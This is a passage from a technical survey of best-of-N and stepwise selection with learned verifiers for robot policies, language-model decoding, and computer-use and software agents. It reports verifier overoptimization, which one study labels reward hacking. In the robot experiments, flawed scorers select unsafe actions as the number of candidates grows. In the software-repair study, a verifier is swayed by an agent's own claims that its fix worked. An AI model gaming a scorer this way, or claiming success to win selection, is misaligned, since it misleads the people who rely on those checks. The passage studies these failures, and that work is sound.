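Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) made the method popular with *RoboMonkey*. They took states recorded while a person operated a robot arm and sampled several actions from a VLA for each one. In each pair of sampled actions, they labeled the one closer to the operator's action as better, so no one had to compare actions by hand. They then trained their verifier, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 20 million of these comparisons.

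At each step, the system samples five actions from OpenVLA, an open model, and fits a Gaussian to their arm movements. It decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open, then draws 16 candidates from the Gaussian, which takes less compute than running OpenVLA 16 times. Sampling and scoring take about 650 milliseconds, so the robot makes about 1.5 decisions a second.

On a real arm with unfamiliar tasks, the system succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone. On simulated tasks closer to the training data, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA.

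The evidence that more samples help is less direct. Kwok and colleagues measured how far the chosen action was from the operator's action in 1,000 recorded states. Always choosing the closest of 10,000 samples would cut OpenVLA's error by 59%. The trained verifier cut it by 21% with 64 samples. V-GPS, an earlier learned scorer, cut it by 6%, and its choices got worse beyond 8 samples.

These figures are for single actions in recorded states, so they don't show that a robot finishes more tasks with 64 samples than with 8. In the simulated tasks, the researchers tried up to 32 candidates and reported only the best setting for each task, which inflates the success rates and makes it impossible to see how they change with N.

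### How much room a policy leaves for selection

In tests that count completed tasks, the gains from sampling more candidates tend to level off early. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) had a vision-language model draw a path on the first camera image, then chose the action chunk that followed the path most closely. In simulation, success stopped improving beyond 8 candidates.

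In *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), choosing the best of 8 action chunks with a learned critic made an early version of a policy nearly as good as the next version. Raising N to 32 gave no further improvement. The same procedure made two better-trained versions worse, and each needed over two more attempts on average. According to the report, this happens because random sampling moves a good policy's actions away from the best ones.

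Selection also helps little when the candidates all lead to the same result. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested one policy on simulated kitchen tasks and found that all candidates had the same outcome in 82% of states. Choosing the best candidate with hindsight raised success by only 1.40 points, and a learned selector did 1.66 points worse than random choice.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports a two-task test in which success rose from 60% with 4 or 8 candidates to 80% with 16. But the selector ran each candidate in a simulator to see if it would succeed, and a deployed robot usually can't do that. Bakshi and Bose found that, with a verifier trained on only 500 comparisons, selecting from 16 or more candidates did worse than executing a single noisy action.

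### Sixty tasks and three kinds of verifier error

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and changed only the verifier. They used a physics simulator as the verifier, so they could choose its errors and compare it with an error-free copy.

The tasks come from the benchmark in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a simulated arm has to finish a job without breaking a constraint. There are four groups of tasks, in which the arm must grasp objects in a safe place, interact with a person, avoid clutter on a table, or avoid a human hand holding something. Each group has five tasks at each of three levels, 60 in all. Level 0 is the basic version, level 1 shifts or moves things, and level 2 introduces objects, positions or wordings absent from training.

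The policy was π0.5, a VLA that the benchmark's makers had fine-tuned on safe demonstrations. At each decision it sampled between 1 and 75 chunks. The verifier simulated five control steps of each chunk and computed

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.5 × task progress.

The paper defines safety as the negative of the number of predicted violations divided by 5, with a minimum of −1. Task progress rewards approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it and moving it to its goal. The robot then executed the five steps of the best chunk and chose again, up to 200 steps (40 decisions).

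The researchers introduced one error at a time:

- Position noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions.
- Under-responsive dynamics make the simulated arm react too weakly to commands.
- Over-responsive dynamics make it react too strongly.

The position noise is large for this task, where moving the gripper 8 centimetres closer to an object is enough to earn the full score for approaching it. The errors affected only the scoring, and the robot moved in the error-free simulator.

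Khattar and colleagues also rescored every chosen chunk in the error-free simulator to get its clean score. A "perfect" verifier picks the chunk with the best clean score. Even this score is only a proxy for success on the whole task, because it covers just the next five steps.

### Results over all 60 tasks

Safe completion means the robot finished the task and violated no constraint. The table compares a single sample from the policy with the best of 75, using 600 episodes per row.

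| Verifier | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| All three errors pooled | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |

(The pooled row combines the three rows above it.)

On average, steering with a flawed verifier did slightly better than no steering. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. Safe completion has a standard error of about 2 points in each row, so the result under position noise is indistinguishable from no steering.

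The perfect verifier reached about 50% safe completion with only 5 candidates and stayed there as the number of candidates grew. The remaining failures must come from the policy's proposals or the five-step score, and more samples don't fix either.

The starting level of 43.8% is low compared with the results Cui and colleagues report for π0.5 on the same groups and levels, which average about 64%. The 200-step limit may explain part of the gap.

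### Tasks where more candidates did harm

In some tasks, safe completion fell as N grew. Khattar and colleagues list these examples:

| Tasks and verifier error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction, level 2, over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Table clutter, level 0, over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
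| Placing a banana, under-responsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan, position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The researchers warn that they chose these cases after seeing the results, because the cases show the effect. The first two rows use 50 episodes per setting and the last three use 10, so the soda can result is a change from five successes to one. When the researchers extended the human-interaction test to 18 runs per task, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the pattern for table clutter was weaker. Other curves rose, or fell and recovered. With position noise, safe completion on the level 2 human-interaction tasks was 56% at N = 5, 48% at N = 30 and 56% again at N = 75.

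Some of the reversals also don't fit the definition of overoptimization, which requires the verifier's own average score to rise. In both over-responsive cases, that score fell between N = 30 and N = 75. The frying pan is a clearer example of overoptimization. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the verifier's average score for the chosen chunks rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their clean score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. With a perfect verifier, the robot placed the pan safely every time.

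### Missed unsafe choices

A robot can pick an unsafe chunk even when its verifier is accurate. One predicted violation lowers the combined score by 0.1, while a new grasp raises it by 0.2, so a chunk that grasps the object but brushes a hand for one step can score higher than a safe chunk that makes no progress. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice. Changing the score's weights or rejecting every chunk with a predicted violation prevents it.

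A missed unsafe choice is a selected chunk that causes a violation the verifier did not predict. To count these, the researchers used decisions saved from episodes with position noise at N = 75, covering the 40 tasks at levels 0 and 1. At each decision, they discarded every chunk with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one with the most task progress, so any unsafe chunk they picked was one the verifier had missed. This rule made 95 missed unsafe choices when limited to the first 5 candidates at each decision and 161, roughly 1% of decisions, when given all 75.

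Part of this rise may come from how the researchers counted. With 5 candidates, they left out the 268 decisions at which every chunk had a predicted violation. With 75 candidates, at least one chunk always looked safe, so they counted those same decisions, which were probably among the more dangerous ones.

Separate evidence comes from episodes with dynamics errors, run at each N with the ordinary weighted score. As N increased, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was under-responsive and from 16 to 42 when it was over-responsive.

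Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one contains a violation the verifier misses. Suppose one chunk in 500 breaks a constraint without the verifier predicting it, and scores best because it takes a shortcut. The robot would then pick such a chunk in 1% of decisions with N = 5 and in 14% with N = 75. The measured rise under position noise was less than twofold, so the missed chunks probably don't always score best, or they recur in the same few states.

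Filtering out chunks with predicted violations can't stop the policy from picking an unsafe chunk whose violation was missed. All chunks with no predicted violation have a safety score of 0, so the weighted score ranks them by task progress alone. If the policy picks a missed unsafe chunk using the weighted score, that chunk has the most task progress among those that look safe, so the policy would still pick it after filtering.

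A filter on whether the verifier predicts a violation can't help, but Khattar and colleagues go too far in concluding that no rule based on the verifier's own predictions can. They didn't test rules that require a minimum predicted distance from the hand, or that reject chunks that become unsafe when the simulator's settings change slightly.

### Softer selection

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n at N = 75, with four temperatures λ measured in units of the typical spread of candidate scores at one decision. The table shows the settings they highlight, with safe completion first and violations second.

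| Verifier error | Top-scoring chunk | Soft selection | λ (in spreads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 1/16 |
| Over-responsive | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 1/8 |
| Position noise | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 1/2 |

Soft selection helped with both dynamics errors and made little difference with position noise. At the highest temperature, where λ was twice the spread, most of the gain over the unsteered policy disappeared. No single temperature was best for both measures under all three errors. The researchers also picked these settings using the same episodes they report, which favours soft selection.

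The 53.0% for the under-responsive arm is higher than the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved by always taking the top chunk. The difference may be due to chance, or it may work better to follow the five-step clean score less closely.

### Recalibrated weights

The researchers also recalibrated the weights on safety and task progress using Wang and colleagues' method for combining several scores, which three of the researchers had developed. For each type of verifier error, they fitted one pair of weights to maximise the clean score of the selected chunks. They then compared the old and new weights under soft selection at N = 75.

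| Verifier error | Original weights | Recalibrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5%, 8.5% | 47.7%, 9.2% |
| Under-responsive | 54.2%, 3.2% | 48.8%, 5.1% |
| Over-responsive | 52.3%, 5.4% | 53.9%, 4.4% |

Recalibration worked best on the level 2 human-interaction tasks with the over-responsive arm, where the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, compared with 34 under soft selection with the original weights. The improvement was small across all tasks with the over-responsive arm, and both measures got worse with the under-responsive arm.

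With position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero. The recalibrated system therefore ignored predicted violations, which is consistent with the rise in both completions and violations. This test also used the same 60 tasks for fitting and evaluation. For the dynamics errors, the researchers fitted the weights on 90 decisions from three tasks and tested them on the other 57 tasks.

For the under-responsive arm, recalibration also made selection three to four times softer. The number multiplying task progress inside the exponential fell from about 326 to 86, and the number multiplying safety fell from 326 to 109. The experiment can't separate the effect of softer selection from the effect of the changed balance between the two scores.

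### What replanning did

After every five steps, the verifier started again from the robot's actual position, so its prediction errors didn't build up from one decision to the next. A robot that missed a grasp could try again, but it couldn't undo a violation, and one violation was enough to spoil an episode. In the banana task with 50 candidates, every episode ended with the banana in place, but 80% included a violation. This difference may also explain why the flawed verifiers kept more of the perfect verifier's gain in completion than of its gain in safety.

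Replanning also repeated the risk of missing a violation. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of a missed violation, an episode of 40 decisions would have a 33% chance of at least one. Real decisions aren't independent, because a robot that has moved close to a hand is likely to stay there for several decisions, and the same flawed verifier selects the action each time. The number of episodes with two or more missed unsafe choices rose with N under all three errors. Bakshi and Bose likewise warn that a closed-loop planner has many chances to reach the states where its scorer does worst.

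Khattar and colleagues didn't vary how often the robot replanned, so their results don't show which effect was larger. Zhang and Shah did vary it with their path-following verifier, and found no significant loss in performance when the robot executed up to 10 steps before choosing again.

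## Choosing again at every step: model predictive control applied to text generation

Best-of-n decoding chooses only once, but a decoder can also choose repeatedly, like a robot that picks the best of N sampled actions every few commands. The decoder splits a reply into steps, such as lines of a program or stages of a calculation, samples several versions of the next step, keeps one and continues from there. This gets much more reward from the same amount of generated text if the scorer can judge unfinished replies. Otherwise, a bad early choice can ruin the whole reply.

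### Predictive-Decoding

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, applied model predictive control to text. They first tested whether language models look ahead when they write. On 63% of GSM8K problems, a search found a solution that was clearly more probable under Llama-3-8B than the one the model had written by picking the most likely step each time. The share was 77% among the problems the model got wrong and 57% among those it got right.

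Their algorithm, Predictive-Decoding, settles one step at a time:

1. Sample K continuations of the text so far, each running a few steps past the one to be decided.
2. Give each continuation a score s. By default, s is the probability that the language model assigns to the continuation, but a reward model can supply the score instead.
3. Draw one continuation with probability proportional to exp(s/τ).
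4. Keep its first step and discard the rest. If the task has an environment, execute that step and read the real response.
5. Add the result to the text and return to step 1.

The number τ is a temperature, so steps 1 to 3 are soft best-of-n applied to short continuations. If several continuations begin with the same step, that step's weight is the sum of theirs. Ma and colleagues mostly used K = 8, a lookahead of five or six steps and τ = 0.01, which makes the weighting very sharp. In one of their examples, two continuations scored 0.93 and 0.74, so the higher one got nearly 200 million times the weight of the other.

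To save computation, the algorithm keeps old continuations in a pool. After it commits a step, it adds any earlier continuation that begins with the steps committed so far to the new candidates. Unlike MPPI's carried-over plan, the pool only adds candidates and does not change the base policy.

### What lookahead added in 2024

AlfWorld is a text simulation of household chores in which an agent types commands such as "open fridge 1" and reads what happens. With Llama-3.1 70B and a limit of 20 steps, Predictive-Decoding raised the success rate from 19.4% to 44.0%, but used about 50 times as much computation as simply acting. More computation doesn't always help, since a method that writes out its reasoning between actions used 11 times as much as simply acting and succeeded 18.7% of the time. On a set of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, Predictive-Decoding gained less, going from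 35.0% to 38.3%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

Ma and colleagues also tested the algorithm on GSM8K with Math-Shepherd, a reward model that scores maths solutions, in place of the language model's own probabilities.

| Method (Llama-3-8B) | Computation for generating text (trillions of operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.6 | 70.4% |
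| Ranking several whole answers | 44.5 | 85.9% |
| Guided Decoding (keeps the best partial solutions at each step) | 276.2 | 86.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 360.0 | 85.5% |
| Predictive-Decoding | 182.3 | 87.9% |
| Predictive-Decoding, larger budget | 360.5 | 89.9% |

Predictive-Decoding did best, but ranking whole answers used only an eighth to a quarter as much computation. On a sample of 189 problems, Ma and colleagues found that the performance of ranking levelled off with more computation, while Predictive-Decoding kept improving. The case for lookahead is weaker without a reward model. On GSM8K, Predictive-Decoding reached 78.5%, while a majority vote among eight ordinary answers reached 80.9% with about a third of the computation. On the harder MATH problems, Predictive-Decoding led by 34.0% to 31.8%.

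A longer lookahead helped programming much more than school maths. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Steps of lookahead | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 52.4% |
| 6 | 78.5% | 57.3% |

The effect of K, the number of continuations, is harder to see. On HumanEval, accuracy was 51.2%, 54.3%, 50.6% and 57.3% with 2, 4, 6 and 8 continuations, and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Reusing old continuations raised accuracy at every K, by 1 to 8 points.

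### Imagined and real responses

In a maths solution, lookahead needs no dynamics model, because adding a line changes the text in an exactly predictable way. In AlfWorld, the language model has to predict how the house will respond to each command, and its predictions are often wrong. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate intermediate actions and compared the ratings with human ones. The correlation was 0.13 when the model was given only the past, 0.29 when it was also given its own predicted future, and 0.52 when the future came from an accurate simulator. Most errors were too optimistic.

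In one task, the agent had to look at a bowl under a desk lamp. The continuation that scored 0.93 predicted that the bowl was in a drawer, while the one that scored 0.74 predicted that it was on a second desk, where the agent eventually found it. The wrong prediction did little harm because the agent took one action at a time and read the real response, and it finished the task in eight steps. Replanning corrects a robot's motion errors in the same way.

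### Why choosing at every step needs fewer samples

Suppose a reply has m independent steps, each with a standard normal reward, and the reward of the whole reply is their sum. Let Eₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so Eₙ is roughly √(2 log n).

The total reward of a reply has a standard deviation of √m, so the best of n whole replies has an expected total of √m · Eₙ. That is a gain of Eₙ/√m per step. For a gain of ε per step, we need √(2 log n) to be about ε√m, which gives

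n ≈ exp(mε²/2).

Choosing the best of n versions at each step gains Eₙ per step for any number of steps m, so the same gain of ε per step needs only about exp(ε²/2) versions of each step.

With m = 10 and n = 16, Eₙ is 1.77:

| | Best of 16 whole replies | Best of 16 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps generated | 160 | 160 |
| Calls to the scorer | 16 | 160 |
| Gain per step | 0.56 | 1.77 |
| Total gain | 5.6 | 17.7 |
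| KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | 1.8 | 18.3 |

Choosing among whole replies means taking each reply's good and bad steps together, so matching a gain of 1.77 per step would take about 50 million replies.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives the same contrast for tokens with a reward of either 0 or 1. If a token has reward 1 with probability μ, the best of n draws has reward 1 with probability 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. With μ = 0.5, two draws per token raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75, however long the reply is. By the earlier bound, choosing among whole replies of 1,000 tokens takes at least 485 million samples to raise the average by 0.1. Choosing token by token requires running the scorer on every candidate token, which may take too much computation if the scorer is a large model.

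The paper also shows that choosing once per reply and choosing at every step have the same ideal policy when the score is an average over m independent tokens. In that case, exp(score/λ) is a product with one factor per token, so reweighting each token separately at temperature mλ gives exactly q*, the ideal reweighted policy for whole replies. Choosing at every step approximates q* with far fewer samples.

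### The KL divergence adds up

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into a sum, so the divergences from successive selections add up. By the earlier bound for a single choice, m choices among n candidates therefore cost at most

m · (log n − (n − 1)/n),

which is 18.3 nats for ten choices among 16.

Stepwise selection uses its divergence as efficiently as the other method in the table, but it uses ten times as much for the same length of text. With normal rewards, the largest total gain that any policy can achieve at a divergence of D nats is √(2mD), which is 6.1 at 1.8 nats and 19.2 at 18.3 nats. Both methods reach 92% of this limit.

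That is worth doing with a perfect scorer, but with a learned one it may push selection past the peak in true reward. Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 used earlier, gives a true gain of 0.90 at 1.8 nats and −0.30 at 18.3 nats. These figures only illustrate the risk, because the law describes selection among whole replies and a step scorer could have quite different values of α and β. The best n will probably be much smaller for stepwise selection than for whole-reply selection.

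### Controlled decoding

A reward model trained on finished replies may score unfinished ones inaccurately. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate prefix scorer to estimate the value of an unfinished reply, meaning the average final reward if the base policy completes it.

They compare two ways to train the scorer. One samples replies from the base policy and labels every prefix with the final reward of its reply, so the scorer learns the average reward over the different endings. The other, which they call CD-Q, trains the value of a prefix to match the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. CD-Q uses the real reward only at the end of a reply, and it can learn from replies that the base policy didn't write.

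The decoder then samples K versions of the next block of M tokens, keeps the version with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the reply ends. If M covers the whole reply, this is best-of-n. Users can read each block as soon as the decoder chooses it, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until all the replies are complete.

Mudgal and colleagues first used the length of the reply as the reward, because length can't be overoptimized. Blockwise selection among 6 candidates gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. This is consistent with the KL bound if a reply has about three blocks, since choosing among 6 candidates adds at most 0.96 nats per block and choosing once among 50 adds at most 2.93.

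The results were less favourable when the reward was a learned model of helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger language model, used as the judge, preferred replies from blockwise selection to the base policy's by a wide margin. But at the same KL divergence, neither prefix scorer matched best-of-n, and CD-Q also fell short of it on summaries of Reddit posts. A likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model they learned from. On test pairs of complete replies, they agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

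Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL divergence. They require more choices per reply, and each choice is based on less new text. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting above that.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger advantage for blocks. With 256-token replies and 16-token blocks, choosing among 4 candidates per block beat best-of-16 on the lowest of several rewards. The KL bound is about 10 nats for the 16 block choices and 1.8 for best-of-16. The test used the same rewards that the decoder optimised, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the replies.

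### When one bad step spoils the answer

If rewards add up over steps, choosing at every step with a mediocre scorer can beat choosing among whole replies with a perfect one. In the ten-step example, it does so as long as the step scorer's correlation with the true reward of a step is above 1/√10, or about 0.32.

A maths solution is different because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Suppose each of ten steps goes wrong 20% of the time and no later step can repair it. A single solution is right 11% of the time, and at least one of 16 solutions is right 84% of the time. To do as well as a perfect checker that picks from 16 whole solutions, a decoder that chooses at every step has to keep a sound step about 98% of the time. If it kept one 95% of the time, it would solve only 60% of the problems.

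Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this case in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it still reaches the right answer. In their model, a candidate's score is its true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. A decoder that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate fails at a step if a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one.

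For any cutoff, the decoder fails if every viable candidate scores below it and at least one dead end scores above it, so the probability of that event is a lower bound on the failure rate. With four viable candidates and twelve dead ends, and no viable candidate more than one standard deviation of the noise ahead of any dead end, the best cutoff gives a lower bound of 14%. If every step is like this, the decoder survives ten steps at most 22% of the time.

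Beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step, which makes failure less likely because dead ends would have to fill every place. Joo and Klabjan also warn that sampling more candidates adds dead ends that might get lucky scores. In the simplest version of their model, though, more candidates still help. That version assumes that all viable candidates have the same true value, all dead ends have the same lower value, and the scorer is unbiased, so a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be viable. For more candidates to hurt, the scorer's errors would have to differ between viable candidates and dead ends, as when wrong maths answers have a wider spread of scores than right ones.

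### Tests on maths problems

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two approaches on 23 sets of maths problems. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its matching process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 whole solutions is right | 79.8% |
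| Best of 8 whole solutions | 72.7% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Best of 6 at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 at each step | 71.2% |
| Beam search, 4 partial solutions kept | 71.8–71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |

Choosing at every step was no better than choosing once and generated considerably more text. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help. The differences between the selection methods were small, and beam search and tree search performed statistically indistinguishably from best-of-8.

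The correlation between a partial solution's score and whether its final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The decoder therefore makes its first choices using its least predictive scores. Cinquin and colleagues take the lower early correlation as a sign that the scorer assigns credit badly to early steps. But some of the difference is unavoidable, because the outcome is still open early in a solution, and even the exact probability of success would correlate less with the result at that point.

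Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that stepwise selection helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones. They ran beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, compared it with sampling the same number of solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

With a process reward model on GSM8K, beam search led independent sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, with a scorer trained to predict the final outcome, independent sampling caught up at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The gap was generally wider on harder problems, where search should be most useful.

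Beam search did worse than independent sampling even though it generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. The comparison favours independent sampling, however, because it assumes a perfect checker that can find the right answer among 32.

To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any ending was right. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had generated viable partial solutions at some step, but the scorer had dropped all of them. In the other failures, the model never produced a viable next step. Sampling more candidates helps only with this second kind of failure.

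### Newer step scorers and planners

Recent work tries to make stepwise selection safer by changing the selection rule, the scorer or the lookahead. Joo and Klabjan's own remedy changes the rule. They assume that similar partial solutions get similar scoring errors, so a beam full of near-copies can be wrong all at once. Their method subtracts a penalty from the total score of the solutions it keeps, equal to

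B · √(sum of the similarities between all pairs kept, including each with itself),

where B measures how large the errors may be. Two identical solutions cost 2B and two unrelated ones cost 1.41B, so the method swaps a duplicate for an unrelated solution if that lowers the total score by less than 0.59B. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary step-guided search, and the method beat the other baselines in 14 of 16 settings.

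How a step scorer is trained also affects how many candidates it can handle. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares scorers in a beam search that keeps 4 partial solutions and expands each into 4, 8 or 12. A scorer trained jointly on step labels and final outcomes, with the paper's own method, did best overall. With 12 expansions, its 4-billion-parameter version beat a scorer trained on outcomes alone by 4.9 points on both maths benchmarks. A scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of expansions.

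Other methods use lookahead to give the scorer more text to judge. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) extends 16 partial replies in parallel, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and uses two short simulated continuations to decide whether to accept a revision. On HumanEval, it beat a simpler version with the same reward model by 9 to 15 points, depending on the language model. The simpler version lacked both lookahead and revisions, so lookahead may not account for the whole gain. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) also uses short continuations to score each step, and it favours solutions whose estimated quality should rise from one step to the next.

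Lookahead doesn't help every model. *MAXS* (2026), a paper on lookahead for agents, compares Guided Decoding with φ-Decoding, which simulates future steps before choosing. With one language model, φ-Decoding averaged 54.5% over five benchmarks and Guided Decoding averaged 47.9%. With another, φ-Decoding did slightly worse, averaging 34.5% to Guided Decoding's 35.4%.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in an environment. Its planner, modelled on MPPI, samples several candidate actions and uses a world model to predict and evaluate their results before the agent acts.

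## Choosing among whole runs or single actions of software and computer-use agents

A language-model agent that repairs software or operates a desktop repeatedly reads the current state, such as a screenshot or a program's output, and issues a command. One complete attempt at a task is called a run, and it often takes dozens of commands. Because the model samples its commands, two runs of the same task can differ, so a user can generate several candidates, either whole runs or single commands, and select among them.

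| Design | How it finds out where a candidate leads | What it needs | Nearest control procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run selection | Runs the agent n times and compares the results | n copies of the system in the same starting state | Random shooting over the whole task |
| Per-step selection | Predicts or judges each command before executing one | A scorer for single commands, often with a model of the environment | Model predictive control with a learned dynamics model |
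| Tree search | Executes a command, reads the result, and goes back if it looks bad | Reversible actions, or saved states to return to | Planning in a simulator that can restore any earlier state |

Unlike the plans in random shooting, each run is closed loop, because the agent reads error messages and reacts to them as it goes.

### Ten attempts at a desktop task

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested whole-run selection on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script checks the final state of the machine. Their method, Behavior Judge, works as follows:

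1. Start n virtual machines from the same state and let the agent attempt the task in each.
2. For every command, give a vision-language model the screenshots from before and after, and have it write down what changed.
3. Put the n lists of changes into one prompt, with the first and last screenshots of each run, and ask a judge model to pick the best run.

The table shows both the success rate of the selected run and the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect judge would achieve.

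| Agent's model | n | Average single run | Selected run | At least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 49.8% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 62.6% | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% | about 79% |

The 79% follows from other figures in the paper. The ten runs disagreed on 159 of the 361 tasks, and the judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of those, or about 125. It succeeded on about 252 tasks in total, so all ten runs must have succeeded on the other 127 or so. Adding the 159 gives about 286 tasks on which at least one run succeeded. A random pick would have succeeded on roughly 62% of the disputed tasks, so the judge closed somewhat less than half of the gap between random and perfect selection.

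The selected run succeeded on 64.7% of tasks when there were two GPT-5 runs to choose from, 66.1% with three, 68.0% with four and 66.9% with five. The drop at five is too small to mean much, because each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points and another table in the paper gives 66.5% for four runs.

The kind of judge mattered more than adding or removing a run or two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted an earlier judge that rates each run separately from 1 to 5 and picks the highest-rated one. It gained slightly at around four GPT-5 Mini runs, but with ten it reached 50.4%, hardly better than an average run. The judge that compared all ten side by side reached 60.2%.

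Mixing models can raise the chance that at least one run succeeds without raising the chance that the selected run does. One run each from GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave at least one success on 80.5% of tasks, the highest of any mixture of four, but the selected run succeeded on only 68.4%. Four runs of Opus 4.5 alone gave at least one success on fewer tasks (74.5%), but the selected run succeeded on more (69.9%).

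The OSWorld script accepts only one solution per task, so it sometimes rejects a good run. The researchers rechecked the 35 tasks on which the judge had apparently chosen wrongly and decided that only 12 were real mistakes, which raises the judge's accuracy from 78.4% to 92.8%. They report no similar check of the runs that the script had passed, so the correction could only increase the figure.

Eight of the 12 mistakes came from a wrong description of a run, such as one that missed the minus sign in front of a colour setting. In the other four, the agent handed part of the work to a program, failed to notice that the program had done it, and spoiled the result by carrying on by hand. These runs produced long lists of visible changes, and the judge preferred them to runs in which the program finished the job in one step.

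### Tests and learned verifiers for software repair

In software tasks, the scorer can execute a candidate, which gives it better evidence than screenshots. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled 26 runs of a 32-billion-parameter agent on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from GitHub. Each run ends in a patch, and the benchmark uses hidden tests to check whether the patch fixes the bug. The researchers could not use those tests to choose among the runs, so they built two scorers.

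One scorer was a second agent that wrote ten new tests for each bug. A patch's score was the number of these tests it passed, provided no other candidate broke fewer of the project's existing tests. The other scorer was a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the whole run and predicted "yes" or "no" on whether the patch was right. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

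| Selection from 26 runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single run | 34.4% |
| Learned verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| At least one run right | 64.4% |

Each scorer levelled off at around 43% for a different reason. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one, so many candidates tied. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The learned verifier gives every run a different score, but its scores depended partly on the agent's own commentary. When Jain and colleagues gave it only the patch, its success rate fell to 37.6%. In one incorrect run, the verifier's attention was highest on passages where the agent said its fix worked.

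The combined scorer keeps the candidates that the learned verifier rates highest, ranks those by tests passed, and uses the verifier again to break ties. Filtering first reduces the chance that a bad test promotes a poor patch, and it raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

Improving the scoring also raised the success rate more than adding candidates did, and it took less computation. Going from 16 repair runs to 21 raised the rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead raised it to 49.3%.

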